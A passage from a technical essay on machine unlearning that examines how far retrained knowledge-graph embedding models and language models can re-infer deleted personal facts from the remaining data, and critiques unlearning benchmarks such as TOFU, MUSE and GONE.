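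The drop from the first column to the second is the average counterpart of the memorisation score described earlier. For TransE on FB15k-237, the drop is only 0.052, partly because the original model had not memorised much. After 100 passes through the data, it scored just 0.273 on facts it had trained on. The drop can be larger for a model that memorises more.

Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Knowledge Graph Unlearning with Zeroth-order Information*, also point out that the deleted triples are in effect a special test set for a retrained model. They deleted a tenth of the triples in FB15k-237 and in YAGO3-10, a graph mostly about people. Their original models scored 0.517 and 0.566 on those triples. Retraining lowered the scores to 0.325 and 0.280, about 63% and 49% of the original values. The levels may not be strictly comparable, because before any deletion the FB15k-237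 model scored 0.517 on the triples to be deleted and 0.471 on the others, a gap too large for a random sample of that size.

Researchers disagree about whether the surviving score is a fault. *Unlearning of Knowledge Graph Embedding via Preference Optimization* (Liu, Ke and colleagues, 2025) treats a model's ability to infer deleted triples from the remaining ones as incomplete forgetting. Its summary measures reward a lower score on the deleted facts, however low that score gets, and on FB15k-237 its method reached 0.158 where full retraining gave 0.203. Fazel and colleagues would call that over-forgetting, because the edited model ranks the deleted facts lower than a model that never saw them does. Ranking a deleted fact too low can also reveal the deletion. If a model ranks Portugal first for everyone else born in Porto but near the bottom for Ana, an observer may well suspect that someone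 deleted a fact about Ana.

### What a score of 0.22 shows

A model can get a mean reciprocal rank of 0.22 by ranking the right entity first for 22% of the queries and thousands of places down for the others, or by ranking it fourth or fifth every time, so the score doesn't show how often the model's first choice is right. Random ranking of 14,541 entities would score about 0.0007 on average, so the retrained models certainly do better than chance. But chance is a weak comparison, because a model can far exceed it without using any information about the person in question.

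*Observed versus latent features for knowledge base and text inference* (Toutanova and Chen, 2015) tested a baseline that uses only how often each entity fills each position of a relation. It learns, for instance, that the United States is a common nationality. It ranks nationalities the same way for every person, apart from the removal of other known answers. On the test facts of FB15k-237 it scored 0.235, higher than all three retrained models in Fazel and colleagues' experiment, which scored between 0.205 and 0.220 on test facts.

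The comparison is inexact because Toutanova and Chen limited the candidates to entities of a plausible type, but on an earlier version of the dataset this restriction changed the baseline's score by only 0.001. Embedding models can also do better than the ones in Fazel and colleagues' table. Toutanova and Chen's best, a combination of two simple models, scored 0.266 on the same test facts, 0.031 above the baseline. This small lead roughly indicates how much the entities' other facts contributed.

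So the average of 0.22 is weak evidence that a model can reconstruct facts about individuals. If half the people in a graph are American, a model that ranks the United States first for everyone recovers half of the deleted nationalities, but its predictions contain no information about any particular person beyond how common each nationality is. The average may still include cases like Ana's, in which a birthplace narrows the answer to one country. To separate such cases from guesses based on frequency, one would have to score the frequency baseline on the same deleted facts and look at those on which the embedding model does better.

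WordNet, a graph of word meanings, is a cleaner test because its relations mostly link a meaning to a broader or narrower one, and few meanings are the answer to many questions. Toutanova and Chen's frequency baseline scored only 0.029 on WN18, a dataset drawn from WordNet. Liu and colleagues deleted a tenth of WN18RR, a revised version of WN18, and retrained TransE on the rest. TransE scored 0.182 on the deleted facts, far more than frequency seems able to explain, compared with 0.596 on the retained facts.

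In a longer experiment, Liu and colleagues deleted a fifth of each original graph at a time, retraining after every step and testing on everything deleted so far. The scores below are theirs. The average number of facts per entity is calculated from the sizes of their datasets, with each triple counted once for each of its two entities.

| Share of graph deleted | FB15k-237: facts left per entity | FB15k-237: score on deleted facts | WN18RR: facts left per entity | WN18RR: score on deleted facts |
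|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 34 | 0.201 | 3.6 | 0.166 |
| 40% | 26 | 0.210 | 2.7 | 0.127 |
| 60% | 17 | 0.203 | 1.8 | 0.080 |
| 80% | 8.5 | 0.173 | 0.9 | 0.026 |

In WN18RR, the model gets worse at predicting deleted facts as the supporting facts are removed. By the last step, 18,603 triples remain for 40,943 entities, so thousands of entities can't appear in any triple, and the score on deleted facts is close to zero. In FB15k-237, the model does nearly as well after losing four-fifths of the graph as after losing one-fifth. The remaining eight or nine facts per entity may be enough to fix most entities' positions. But a random fifth of the graph also preserves which answers are common, so a model that relied on frequency alone would show the same stability. The FB15k-237 results fit both explanations. The WN18RR results are better evidence that a model uses supporting facts when the graph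 has them.

### When the graph holds the fact twice

Support for a deleted fact is strongest when the graph still contains the same fact in another form. Researchers discovered how much this matters by accident, while testing link prediction on two datasets that Bordes and colleagues had used, FB15k from Freebase and WN18 from WordNet. Many relations in these datasets come in inverse pairs. *Realistic Re-evaluation of Knowledge Graph Completion Methods* (2020) gives an example from WN18, where one triple records that Europe has Estonia as a part and another records that Estonia is part of Europe. If a random split puts one of them in the training data and the other in the test data, the test requires hardly any prediction. For 70.3% of FB15k's test triples, the reverse triple was in the training data.

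Toutanova and Chen used a broader count, which includes any direct link between the same two entities in the training data. They found one for 80.9% of FB15k's test triples and 94.0% of WN18's. They then built a second baseline that looks at nothing but such links. For their new dataset, FB15k-237, they kept only one relation from each set of inverses and near-duplicates, and removed every test triple whose two entities had a direct link in the training data. These are the mean reciprocal ranks on both versions, with candidates limited to plausible types:

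| Model | FB15k | FB15k-237 |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency only | 0.217 | 0.235 |
| Direct links mainly | 0.791 | 0.063 |
| DistMult, an embedding model | 0.631 | 0.253 |

The model that relied on direct links went from best to worst. DistMult, which rates a triple by multiplying its three embeddings coordinate by coordinate and summing the products, lost more than half its score. Predicting from frequency alone worked about as well as before.

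Dettmers and colleagues later confirmed that the leak was severe. Their simple program, which detects inverse relations and reverses triples, matched or beat the best published models on both FB15k and WN18. To close the leak in WN18, they cut its 18 relations to 11, creating WN18RR. *Realistic Re-evaluation* reports that a similar program ranked the right answer first 96.4% of the time on WN18.

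A model can also restore a deleted triple if its inverse remains. For example, a curator might delete (Estonia, part of, Europe) but overlook (Europe, has part, Estonia). Restoring the deleted triple is particularly easy for TransE, which can represent "part of" as a shift by r and "has part" as a shift by −r, so that the two triples always have the same distance. On WN18, Bordes and colleagues' TransE ranked the correct entity in the top ten of about 41,000 for 89.2% of test queries.

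The experiments on deleted facts in the previous two sections mostly used datasets with this redundancy removed. A graph in everyday use may still have it, so deleting a fact but not its inverse could achieve much less than one would expect from the 0.22. A careful curator would delete both, but indirect support such as Ana's birthplace would remain. Toutanova and Chen illustrate link prediction with Barack Obama's nationality, which a model could predict from his birth in Honolulu and Honolulu's location in the United States.

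A model may fail to extract an answer that the graph contains. On FB15k, DistMult scored 0.631, while a baseline with access to the direct links scored 0.791. Toutanova and Chen were surprised that embedding models with hundreds of dimensions had not matched the baseline. Someone who holds the remaining graph may therefore be able to infer more from it than the model does.

### A telephone number, and a whole person

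Other facts, at the opposite extreme, have no support. Suppose the graph stores Ana's telephone number as an entity, and only one triple links it to Ana. Once that triple is deleted, no remaining fact constrains the number's position. In TransE, the number starts training at a random position and then moves only when the algorithm picks it as a wrong answer, which tends to push it away from the position predicted for that query's answer. A retrained model should rank the number no better than chance, and perhaps worse.

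WN18RR has a small version of this problem. *Knowledge Graph Embedding for Link Prediction* (2020) notes that 212 entities in the test set never occur in the training set, which makes about 6.7% of the test facts impossible to predict with any confidence. The model can recover Ana's telephone number as easily as a nationality if the graph also lists that number for her husband and most couples in the graph share a number, so the failure has little to do with the digits being arbitrary.

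Xiao and colleagues define entity deletion as the removal of all triples that contain the entity, as subject or object. If Ana is deleted this way, k in the formula above falls to zero and there is no average to compute. Nothing in the remaining graph would lead a model trained on it to place Ana at (0, 0) or any other point, so the model can't infer from Porto that her nationality is Portugal. At best, it can predict a common nationality.

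The experiments with random deletion provide little evidence about what happens when a person asks a company to erase everything about them. Fazel and colleagues' forget set included facts about 11,412 of the 14,541 entities in FB15k-237, but on average an entity lost only about a tenth of its facts, so the deletions resembled a long list of scattered corrections. If a company erased everything about one person, a retrained model would have far less information from which to predict the deleted facts.

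Entity deletion also removes information about other entities, because a fact about Ana is usually a fact about someone else too. Deleting her removes the triple that names her as Rui's mother, which is a supporting fact about Rui. The damage is small for a person with a few dozen triples, but deleting Portugal would remove the nationality of every Portuguese person in the graph. If a developer edits the model instead of retraining it, overwriting Ana's vector with random numbers does not erase her completely, because her facts also affected the vectors for Porto and Portugal. By the same formula, one fact has less effect on an entity's vector when the entity has many other facts, so the effect should be slight for a city with hundreds of facts and much larger for a relative with only two or three.

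## How far language models fill in missing facts unaided

A knowledge graph model answers every query by computing scores from its embeddings. With a language model, someone could recover Ana's missing nationality in three ways. The model might infer it in a single pass through its layers and write "Portugal" immediately. It might first write that Ana was born in Porto and that Porto is in Portugal, then answer. Or it might only answer separate questions about her birthplace and the city, leaving the person asking to draw the conclusion. In that case, the model only needs to have kept the supporting facts.

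Answering in one pass is the closest counterpart of link prediction, because the inference has to come from the model's weights. The evidence on whether it does is mixed and changed considerably during 2026.

### Learning a city from its distances

Suppose a developer removes every statement of a fact from the training data but leaves indirect evidence for it. A model trained on the remaining data is like a retrained reference. Treutlein and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, tested whether such a model could still learn the fact. They gave five real cities, including Paris and Lagos, meaningless names such as "City 50337". They then fine-tuned GPT-3.5, which means training the finished model further, on about 5,000 statements per city giving its distance and direction from known places. These places were all at least 2,000 kilometres away, and no statement gave the city's real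 name or country.

When the researchers asked the model which city this was, it gave the right name 56% of the time, averaged over ten fine-tuned copies. Asked to pick the local food from a list that otherwise came from neighbouring countries, it gave the right one a probability of 57%. The model essentially failed when the researchers instead put up to 200 of the same statements in the prompt and allowed no written reasoning. They concluded that it had probably worked out the cities during training, not when they asked. TransE would do something similar, because the distances would fix a position for the new name, and a name that ends up beside Paris shares whatever TransE has learned about Paris. But the researchers fine-tuned the language model through OpenAI's service and could not look inside it to check.

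The task gave the model more evidence than it would usually have, since few people appear in thousands of consistent statements that together determine a single fact. The model did worse on harder tasks. It could write out simple arithmetic functions after seeing only inputs and outputs, but it struggled with more complicated ones. When the outputs came from an unnamed mixture of two functions, it identified the pair more often than chance but still did poorly. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks the researchers gave to both.

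Researchers call this ability out-of-context reasoning, because the evidence is in the training data and not in the prompt. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) traces the term to a 2023 experiment by Berglund and colleagues, who fine-tuned a model on text saying that a fictional chatbot speaks German. The model then replied in German when prompted as that chatbot. Later work found that models fine-tuned to choose risky options could describe themselves as risky, although no training example described them that way.

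### How a model fills a blank cell

The training data omits Ana's nationality but gives the nationality of other people born in Porto. *Generalization or Hallucination?* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) studied this kind of inference using invented people. The researchers divided the people into five groups and gave each group a city and a language. The training text stated everyone's city but the language of only a fifth of the people. Five language models with seven to nine billion parameters then ranked ten candidate answers for each remaining person's language. Three models always put the right language first, and the other two nearly always did.

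Because these models already associated Paris with French, the researchers also tested associations that pretraining could not have taught, such as a country with a programming language, or Paris with Japanese. If a model identified the right kind of answer but ranked the five options at random, two wrong answers would rank above the right one on average. The models did better than that in 17 of 20 tests, though sometimes only slightly. For example, they would infer that Raul codes in Java because other people in Raul's city do. This is similar to Luca's case, in which TransE inferred the wrong nationality from a birthplace.

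Huang and colleagues also explain why the models generalise at all, using a Transformer with a single attention layer. This layer multiplies its input by a value matrix and then by an output matrix. A single merged matrix can represent exactly the same answers. But when the researchers trained both versions, the merged one memorised the training facts and learned nothing about the missing ones, while the version with separate matrices got them right.

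A table of two people shows the reason in miniature:

| | Lives in Paris | Speaks French |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | 1 | 1 |
| Raul | 1 | x |

The training data does not determine x. Among the solutions that fit the data, gradient descent on a merged matrix favours the one with the smallest sum of squared entries. Here that sum is 3 + x², so x becomes 0 and the model learns nothing about Raul's French. With separate matrices, gradient descent favours the solution with the smallest nuclear norm, which is the sum of the matrix's singular values and tends to be small when the rows follow a common pattern. For x between 0 and 1, the nuclear norm is √(4 + (1 − x)²), which falls from 2.24 at x = 0 to 2 at x = 1, so x becomes 1 and the model infers that Raul speaks French.

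If the training data did state that Raul speaks French, and a developer deleted the statement and retrained, the cell would go blank. A model with separate matrices, as Transformers normally have, would fill it with 1 again. Huang and colleagues prove a lower bound on how far the right answer's score leads the wrong ones for such missing facts. If the scores are scaled so that this lead is at least 1 for every training question, then for the missing facts it is at least √(a/b) or 1, whichever is smaller. Here a is the number of people in each group whose language the training data gives, and b is the number whose language is missing. In their small experiment a was 1 and b was 3, which gives a lead of at least 0.58. The lead disappears only if a is zero, so deleting Raul's language achieves little while the data still gives Alice's.

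The theorem covers one layer whose attention stays fixed, and a large model may behave differently. It also assumes groups of equal size and a rule without exceptions. But it gives a reason, separate from the eigenvector account of geometric memory, why ordinary training might restore a deleted fact.

### Reading a relation with one linear map

TransE gets from any person to that person's nationality by adding the same vector. *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models* (Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2023) similarly found that, for some relations, a single linear transformation of a language model's internal vector for the subject closely approximates how the model arrives at the object. For many other relations, the model answers correctly but no such transformation works, so language models seem to use this method for only some of the facts they store.

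*Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) reports a broader test on five language models with between 0.5 and 14 billion parameters. The researchers fitted a linear map for each relation and checked how highly it ranked the right answer among every word in the model's vocabulary. At the best layer, the mean reciprocal rank was 0.69 for facts about people, 0.58 for companies and 0.44 for films. The maps clearly beat a baseline that always gave the most common answer, so this is stronger evidence about individuals than the graph models' average of 0.22.

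But the training data presumably contained most of these facts, so the maps show how a model stores facts it was trained on. They don't show whether Ana's vector would still point to Portugal if no document had mentioned her nationality, which we would need to know to judge deletion.

### The reversal curse

A knowledge graph model gives the triple (Camila Flores, child, Wyatt Ross) the same score whether the question is who Camila's child is or who Wyatt's parent is. Language models do not have this symmetry. In 2023 Berglund and colleagues reported that models trained on statements of the form "A is B" could not answer questions that required "B is A", and called this the reversal curse. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that this "A is B" wording is loose, because swapping the names in a true sentence can make it false.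 The proper test uses the inverse relation, so a model that has learned that Camila's child is Wyatt should be able to say that Wyatt's mother is Camila.

The failure seems to come from word order. A language model learns to predict the next word from those before it, so a sentence that names Camila before Wyatt trains it to produce Wyatt from Camila, but not the reverse. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) describes controlled experiments in which the models did learn what an inverse relation means, and training on both orders removed most of the failure. The small Transformer that Nishi and colleagues trained on rings had seen many other facts about the same rings in both directions, which may be why it could answer questions about withheld inverse facts. The path-star models also did poorly unless they had seen every edge in both directions.

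The reversal curse can limit reconstruction, because a language model that has read only the inverse of a deleted triple may be unable to answer the original question. In TransE, by contrast, deleting a triple but overlooking its inverse achieves almost nothing. It is doubtful how much the curse helps in practice, because text about well-known people usually states the same fact in both orders. The curse also has exceptions. Treutlein and colleagues' model could work out a function's input from its output after training only on the opposite direction, perhaps because it had learned from earlier text how to invert simple functions.

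### Two hops without writing anything down

TransE predicts Ana's nationality from her birthplace, Porto. To do the same in one pass, before writing anything, a language model has to retrieve Porto within its layers and then use it to retrieve Portugal. Researchers test this with two-hop questions such as "In which country is the city where Ana was born?", where each hop uses one stored fact.

Balesni and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, fine-tuned models including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o on invented facts. The models could not combine two invented facts, but they sometimes succeeded when one of the two was a real fact from their original training. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested three models with one to two billion parameters on real facts. They answered nearly every single-hop question from 20 chains, but only 11 or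 12 of the combined questions in their first wording. A typical mistake was to stop halfway and answer "Denmark" when asked for the capital of Hamlet's country.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation for such failures in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*. They trained an eight-layer Transformer on invented facts and on two-hop questions built from only some of those facts. The model learned to answer new two-hop questions if the second fact had appeared in the two-hop training questions; otherwise accuracy stayed near chance, although the model could recall both facts separately. On two-hop questions, the model had found the intermediate entity by the fifth layer, and the layers above then had to recall the second fact. But in training on single facts, the answer had already formed by the fifth layer and the upper layers only had to pass it on, so they had never needed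 to recall the facts left out of the two-hop questions.

The remedy was a looped design that passes the hidden state through the same layers twice. The model can then recall on the second pass anything it can recall on the first, and the looped model answered every type of two-hop question.

How a model acquired a fact also affects whether it can reason from it. In *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, Shi (2026) tested three models of seven or eight billion parameters on 213 two-hop questions. The models answered 51% to 54% correctly from their own knowledge. Shi then fine-tuned them to change the first fact in each question, for instance by making a person a citizen of Japan. The models almost always repeated the new fact, but only about 30% of their two-hop answers reflected it. When asked for the head of state of the person's country, a model might still name the old country's. The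 middle layers, where the second hop begins, still represented the old country. When Shi replaced that internal state with the model's own representation of Japan, one model's accuracy rose from less than 30% to about 54%.

Many unlearning tests, such as TOFU, fine-tune an existing model on facts about invented people and then try to remove those facts. If Shi is right, a model may be worse at combining these facts than facts it learned in pretraining, and such tests would then understate how much it could reconstruct about a real person. Fine-tuning that changes only a model's outputs could also leave a deleted fact usable as an intermediate step in answering other questions. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) reports tests of six unlearning methods on three models, in which deleted facts were sometimes easier to recover with multi-hop questions than with direct ones. In those cases, the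 model seems to have kept the deleted fact rather than inferred it again from other facts.

### Newer models need fewer written steps

Most of these experiments used small models, and the largest models have improved quickly. Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, wrote questions about real facts, such as "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?", and chose them so that always guessing the most likely answer would score below 5%. GPT-4 answered 9.7% of the two-hop questions correctly and Gemini 3 Pro answered 60%. On three-hop questions they scored 3.9% and 34%. Every model was at or near chance on four-hop questions. Gemini's scores were partly due to 300 meaningless filler numbers added after each question. Without them, it scored 46% on two-hop questions and 18% on three-hop questions. Gemini's reasoning also can't be officially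 switched off, so Greenblatt counted any response that showed reasoning as wrong, but some reasoning may have gone undetected. Chaining facts was not the main obstacle for the best models, since Claude Opus 4.5 did two and three hops perfectly when Greenblatt put tables of the facts in the prompt and repeated the question.

By September 2026 GPT-6 Astra could go further. Subramani, in *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning*, compared it with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol on 24 handwritten prompts, running each at least 20 times and checking that the models had used no reasoning tokens. One group of questions started from a city whose airport bears an inventor's name. The model had to count the letters in the inventor's surname and name the chemical element with that atomic number. The versions differed only in how they described the city, which was always Belgrade:

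| Description of the city | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 100% | 30% |
| The farthest-downstream national capital on the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| The same, on the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| The same, on the longest river through Einstein's birth city | 20% | 0% |

Subramani estimates Astra's limit at roughly four or five hops and Sol's at two or three. The test was informal, but the differences are too large to be due to chance. Astra is reportedly a looped Transformer, though Raschka treats the details of its architecture as rumour in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers*. Subramani suspects that looping explains the improvement, which would fit what Zhang and colleagues found in their small model. OpenAI attributes the improvement to greater intelligence.

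So two hops are no longer a serious obstacle for the best models. But a two-hop question is easier than reconstruction would be, because it tells the model which facts to combine. "Who is the wife of Wyatt's father?" calls for the father's identity and then his wife's. If the direct fact is gone, a model asked "Who is Wyatt's mother?" has to work out by itself that it can combine those two facts, and none of these tests measures whether it does. The experiments with distances and languages are closer to that situation, since their questions gave no hint of the evidence.

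### What the reasoning trace gives away

Written reasoning removes much of the difficulty. The model can write that Wyatt's father is Xavier, then use that sentence to recall Xavier's wife in a separate step. It can also try several lines of reasoning until one works. Reasoning models do this by default, producing a long trace before the final answer.

Maccoby and Wang (2026), in *REDaCT*, tested unlearning in such a model. They fine-tuned DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B on questions, reasoning and answers about fictitious authors, then tried to remove up to a tenth of the authors. Another language model judged the results. The table shows the results for the largest forget set. The trace score runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means no deleted information appears, and utility measures performance on everything else.

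| Method | Answers without a leak | Trace score | Utility (0.787 before) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 19.0% | 0.302 | 0.770 |
| Ascent plus retained loss | 10.3% | 0.155 | 0.717 |
| Training to reply "I don't know" | 16.5% | 0.196 | 0.660 |
| R²MU, made for reasoning models | 100% | 0.999 | 0.549 |
| REDaCT | 100% | 0.983 | 0.786 |

R²MU got its high scores by damaging the model so badly that its reasoning turned into incoherent text on 99% of the questions about deleted authors. REDaCT changes no weights. A separate classifier checks each sentence of the reasoning trace, and at the first leak the system cuts off the trace and inserts a learned vector that steers the model towards a refusal. REDaCT also blocked leaks in the answers to indirect questions, each of which drew on about three deleted facts. This method counts as suppression under the definitions used here, because all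 the facts are still in the model.

The traces did reveal deleted facts, but the model probably hadn't rebuilt them from others. The developers were deleting everything about each author, so few supporting facts remained. In one example, a model meant to have forgotten the author Kalkidan Abera wrote in its reasoning that she was Ethiopian and gave the title of one of her books. It might have guessed the nationality from her name, but nothing about the other authors would have supplied the title, so the title was left over from before the unlearning. For the first three methods, the answers also revealed deleted facts, so those methods had mostly failed to remove the facts from either the traces or the answers.

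*ShadowBench* (2026) gives a clearer case of a reasoning trace that lags behind the answer. When the researchers made a model unlearn Elon Musk, the overlap between its output and the original text collapsed after one pass through the data, but his name kept appearing in its reasoning until the model was close to breaking down. They also selected 50 questions that a Qwen3 model had answered correctly with written reasoning, so its starting accuracy was 100%. When they told it not to mention the subject's name in its reasoning, accuracy fell to 63%. This suggests that writing the name helped the model recall related facts, though the awkward instruction may have caused some of the drop.

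None of these tests separates recall from reconstruction. *CiPO* (2026), another method for reasoning models, has a judge score how far a trace "retains, reconstructs, or hints at" the deleted knowledge, and combines all three in one number. To tell recall from reconstruction, one would have to give the same questions to a retrained reference model and let it reason at the same length. If the reference model also arrived at Wyatt's mother by way of Xavier, the unlearned model's trace would be showing reconstruction, which better deletion of the target fact alone could not prevent.

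### Where the comparison with graph models holds

Like the graph models, language models tend to fill a gap with whatever is true of similar people, and they make the same errors about someone like Luca. They should also be just as unable to recover a telephone number that nothing else in the data depends on. In Huang and colleagues' account, a blank cell takes its value from other people in the same group, and nobody else has Ana's number.

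The inequality that ties a deleted triple to its supporting facts in TransE does not apply to language models, which can give inconsistent answers to logically connected questions, as both the reversal curse and Shi's edits show. A developer may therefore be able to stop a model from naming Ana's nationality in one pass while leaving her birthplace and Porto's location intact. But if the model can reason in writing, it can still combine those two facts to infer her nationality, an extra step that a graph model lacks.

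The size of the effect is also unclear, because no experiment described here retrained a language model without facts it had previously known and then tested it on them. There is therefore no figure to compare with those for retrained graph models, whether the model answers in one pass or reasons in writing first.

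## What unlearning benchmarks count as forgetting

Some unlearning benchmarks include a language model trained without the deleted facts for comparison. The best known is TOFU, a set of questions about fictitious authors. But its reference model is little help in studying reconstruction, because almost nothing in the remaining data is relevant to the missing facts.

### TOFU and its reference model

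Maini and colleagues had GPT-4 write 20 questions and answers about each of 200 invented authors. They fine-tuned two pretrained models, Llama-2-7B and Phi-1.5, on all 4,000 pairs, then tried to make each model forget everything about 2, 10 or 20 of the authors. They compared the result with the same pretrained model fine-tuned only on the other authors, which takes little compute to train.

The truth ratio for a question about a deleted author is the average probability that the model gives to five wrong answers, divided by the probability that it gives to a right one. Both are adjusted for length, and the right answer is paraphrased in case the model has memorised its exact wording. If the wrong answers average 0.3 and the right one gets 0.6, the ratio is 0.5. A model with no idea of the answer should have a ratio near 1.

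They then compare the ratios from the unlearned model with those from the reference, using a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. The test's p-value is the "forget quality". A value near 1 means the test detected no difference, and a value below 0.05 means the two models are recognisably different.

On the smallest forget set, none of the four methods that Maini and colleagues tried reached a forget quality of 0.05. On the larger sets, the models that scored well had become unusable. Within months, *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* (2024) reported a forget quality of 0.99 on the smallest set. Its results come from the training epoch with the highest forget quality, which a developer couldn't identify without a reference model. The smallest set is also easy to pass because it has only 40 questions, so the gap must exceed about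 0.30 before the p-value drops below 0.05. With the 400 questions of the largest set, a gap of 0.10 is enough.

Forget quality rewards matching the reference model, not just withholding the right answer. A method that made the right answer much less likely than the wrong ones would also score low. But a model that produces only gibberish may score well, because it can assign similarly low probabilities to all answers and so resemble the reference. For this reason, Maini and colleagues also report how well the model still answers other questions.

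Two other benchmarks from 2024, MUSE and RWKU, use real subjects. MUSE is based on news articles and the Harry Potter books, and *Forget What Comes Next* (2026) notes that it also supplies a reference model fine-tuned only on the retained text. MUSE scores word-for-word recall of passages separately from knowledge of their content. *K-Bench* (2026) lists four other properties that MUSE covers, including privacy leakage and general usefulness. RWKU is about 200 famous people whom the models know from pretraining, so training a reference model without them would take a lot of compute. It has 13,131 test questions about the people to forget, some designed to trick the model into answering.

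### Why the reference scores so low

TOFU's reference model does about as well on the deleted authors as a model that was never trained on any of TOFU's authors. *Erasing Without Remembering* (Wang, Jing and colleagues, 2025) reports that the reference scored 0.396 on ROUGE-L recall, the share of the correct answer's words that appear in the same order in the model's answer. Before any fine-tuning, Llama-2-7B scored 0.364 on TOFU questions and Phi-1.5 scored 0.440. After fine-tuning on all the authors, they scored 0.985 and 0.869.

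A score of 0.4 is close to the floor, although it looks like partial knowledge. TOFU's answers are full sentences, and *Leak@k* (2025) points out that only a small part of each contains the sensitive information. One right answer is "Carmen Montenegro predominantly writes in the genre of Historical Fiction". A model that wrote "Romance" instead of "Historical Fiction" would still have eight of the ten words and score 0.8.

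The retrained graph models, by contrast, mostly kept more than half of the original models' scores on deleted facts, although TOFU uses different measures. If a fact is almost entirely absent from the reference model, suppressing the fact, matching the reference model and making the fact impossible to infer all require roughly the same result. These aims conflict only when the fact can still be inferred from the reference model. TOFU therefore tests the deletion of facts like Ana's telephone number, and a good result is weak evidence about facts like her nationality.

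The way Maini and colleagues made the data mostly supports this reading. They first generated 50 authors with a simple prompt. GPT-4 gave most of them a birth year between 1970 and 1980, very often 1975, and filled the book titles with words like "echoes" and "whispers". A reference model trained on such authors could have predicted a deleted birth year fairly well. For the final version, the researchers set each author's birthplace, birth year, gender, genre and parents' occupations in advance, and took title words from a database of real books. They wanted a clean test in which they controlled every source of knowledge about the authors. In doing so, they removed many of the regularities from which the reference model could infer a deleted fact, and a test of re-inference needs those regularities.

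Some regularities remain because the prompt told GPT-4 to choose a name that suited the author's birthplace, gender and birth year, and to match the book titles to the genre. It also required the author's full name in every question. A model that learned in pretraining which names are common in which countries can therefore reasonably guess a deleted author's birthplace from the name. *OBLIVIATE* (2025) similarly warns that information leaking in through GPT-4's text may make the comparison with the reference less clear. Wang and colleagues' average doesn't show how the reference did on these more predictable questions.

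TOFU also deletes everything about an author, including book titles that might have revealed the genre. If a developer deleted only the genre, the reference would still have the titles and might guess the genre much better. Maini and colleagues left deleting single facts for later work.

Arbitrary data has an advantage, though. If the reference can't infer a fact, any trace of it in an unlearned model must be residue, whereas a right answer about a predictable fact could come from either residue or re-inference. In an extreme version of this test, *Forget What Comes Next* applies unlearning to a 2.7-billion-parameter model whose pretraining data included sequences disturbed with random noise. No other text could imply the noise, so any trace of it in the model must come from training on those sequences.

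Maini and colleagues also defend their choice as realistic, because they expect deletion requests to mostly concern private individuals who appear in only a few documents. Dahal, Balasubramaniam and Xiong (2026), in *GONE*, argue instead that even little-known people usually have connected facts in the data, such as an employer and a place of residence. Both can be true, because connected facts remain when someone wants one fact removed from a longer biography, but not when the only article that mentions them is removed.

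Arbitrary facts are a sound way to test for residual knowledge, but the results don't apply to predictable facts. A method that always erased all knowledge of a fact could do very well on TOFU but badly on a fact that the reference model can infer.

### Questions that depend on the deleted fact

Several newer benchmarks test more than the original question. If a model should forget that Prince William is the son of Prince Charles, Wang and colleagues also test rephrased questions, questions that use Charles's full name, and the reverse question of who William's father is. Their "one-hop" questions use the deleted fact as a step towards another answer, such as the birthday of Charles's son.

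Wang and colleagues tested 13 unlearning methods on two models with about 1.3 and 7 billion parameters, and the version published in 2026 covers 15. The data came from TOFU, Harry Potter trivia and a collection of real-world facts. On rephrased Harry Potter questions, negative preference optimisation came closer to the retained model than any other existing method, but it scored 63.06 out of 100, compared with 19.58 for the retained model. This 43.48-point gap is the largest problem they report, though it concerns rewording rather than reasoning. The method had mostly taught the model to fail at particular phrasings. They also found that unlearned models still held target facts in their middle layers. Their own method, PERMU, trains a model towards the answers it gives when random noise obscures the subject's name. They report that it improved the forgetting of related questions by up to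 40.73%.

One-hop questions test whether a model can use the deleted fact, not whether it can reconstruct it. For example, a model asked for the birthday of Charles's son has to start from the deleted fact that William is Charles's son. To reconstruct that fact, it would have to infer it from others, such as that William is Harry's brother and that Harry's father is Charles. A model might fail the one-hop question and still reconstruct the fact with some written reasoning.

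*Leak-Resistant Unlearning* has the same limitation, although its questions are more varied. It sorts them into six logical forms, and the loss of accuracy differs widely between forms. After negative preference optimisation, Llama-3.1-8B lost 72% of its accuracy on direct questions, but only 31% on questions that require ruling out alternatives and 27% on those that require reasoning backwards from a false consequence. The pattern isn't stable, since a Qwen3 model lost 29% on direct questions and 84% on backward-reasoning questions after gradient ascent.

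Without a reference model, it is also hard to tell how much of the remaining accuracy is guesswork. One question is about the continent where a man named Louis Joseph held citizenship. A model that has forgotten he was French may still guess "Europe" from his name.

Dahal and colleagues built GONE to measure direct removal of a fact, leakage through reasoning and damage to other knowledge separately. They took facts from Wikidata and common-sense associations from ConceptNet, another knowledge graph. The models already knew these from pretraining. They unlearned each fact using only direct questions, then tested it with paraphrases, inverse questions and chains of two or three hops. The table shows some of their Wikidata results. The three forgetting scores are one minus ROUGE-L recall, so 1 means the output contains none of the right answer. For retained facts, 1 means a complete answer.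 NEDS is their own method, which adds training on neighbouring facts to negative preference optimisation (NPO).

| Model and method | Direct | Inverse | Multi-hop | Retained facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, before unlearning | 0.074 | 0.096 | 0.112 | 0.728 |
| Llama-3-8B, gradient ascent | 0.235 | 0.236 | 0.155 | 0.746 |
| Llama-3-8B, NPO | 0.635 | 0.209 | 0.406 | 0.938 |
| Llama-3-8B, NEDS | 1.000 | 0.725 | 1.000 | 0.698 |
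| Mistral-7B, before unlearning | 0.253 | 0.364 | 0.582 | 0.653 |
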